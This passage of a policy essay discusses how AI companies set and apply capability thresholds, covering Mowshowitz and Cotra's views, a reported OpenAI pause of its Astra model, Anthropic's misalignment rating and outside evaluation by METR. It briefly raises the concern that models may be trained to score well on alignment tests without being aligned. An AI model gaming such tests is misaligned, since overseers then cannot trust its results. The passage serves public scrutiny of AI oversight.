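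Mowshowitz argues that companies should keep to their thresholds even then. Companies were originally meant to decide in advance what they would do if a model reached a given ability, while they had no product waiting and little reason to fool themselves. Once a release is close, people will find reasons why crossing a particular threshold should not count, some of which will sound good. He accepts that companies must be able to loosen rules when they have strong evidence, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones. But he thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is, especially when a company changes a rule just as the rule is about to constrain it.

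He no longer takes the thresholds literally. He expects a leading company to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to treat a model as having crossed one if it is plainly dangerous in the way the threshold was meant to catch. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release. If he is right, the public is relying on the companies' judgement rather than on their written rules.

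Thresholds can still lead to action. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its model Astra in August 2026 after internal tests found that the model had made large advances in programming and cybersecurity. Astra had crossed a threshold that the company had labelled "critical", and outsiders could see which threshold it was and how OpenAI responded. By contrast, Anthropic did not have to respond in any particular way when its rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low".

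Cotra thinks the debate over verifying companies' claims is premature, because the claims are too general for anyone to confirm or refute. Companies report scores on alignment tests, for example, but it is hard to know whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence. Other companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. She concedes that trade secrets will always limit how much can be published.

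More evidence would help with either approach, but it would not settle what a company must do when the evidence is ambiguous. A policy could allow overall judgement about the size of a risk and still fix the default in advance. For instance, if an outside evaluator finds it plausible that a model has crossed a warning threshold, the company would have to apply the next safeguards until someone shows that the model hasn't crossed it. METR's November finding would have triggered such a rule. The rule would also make the evaluator's independence more important. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's spring review of automated research and its October review of misalignment, but did not use it.
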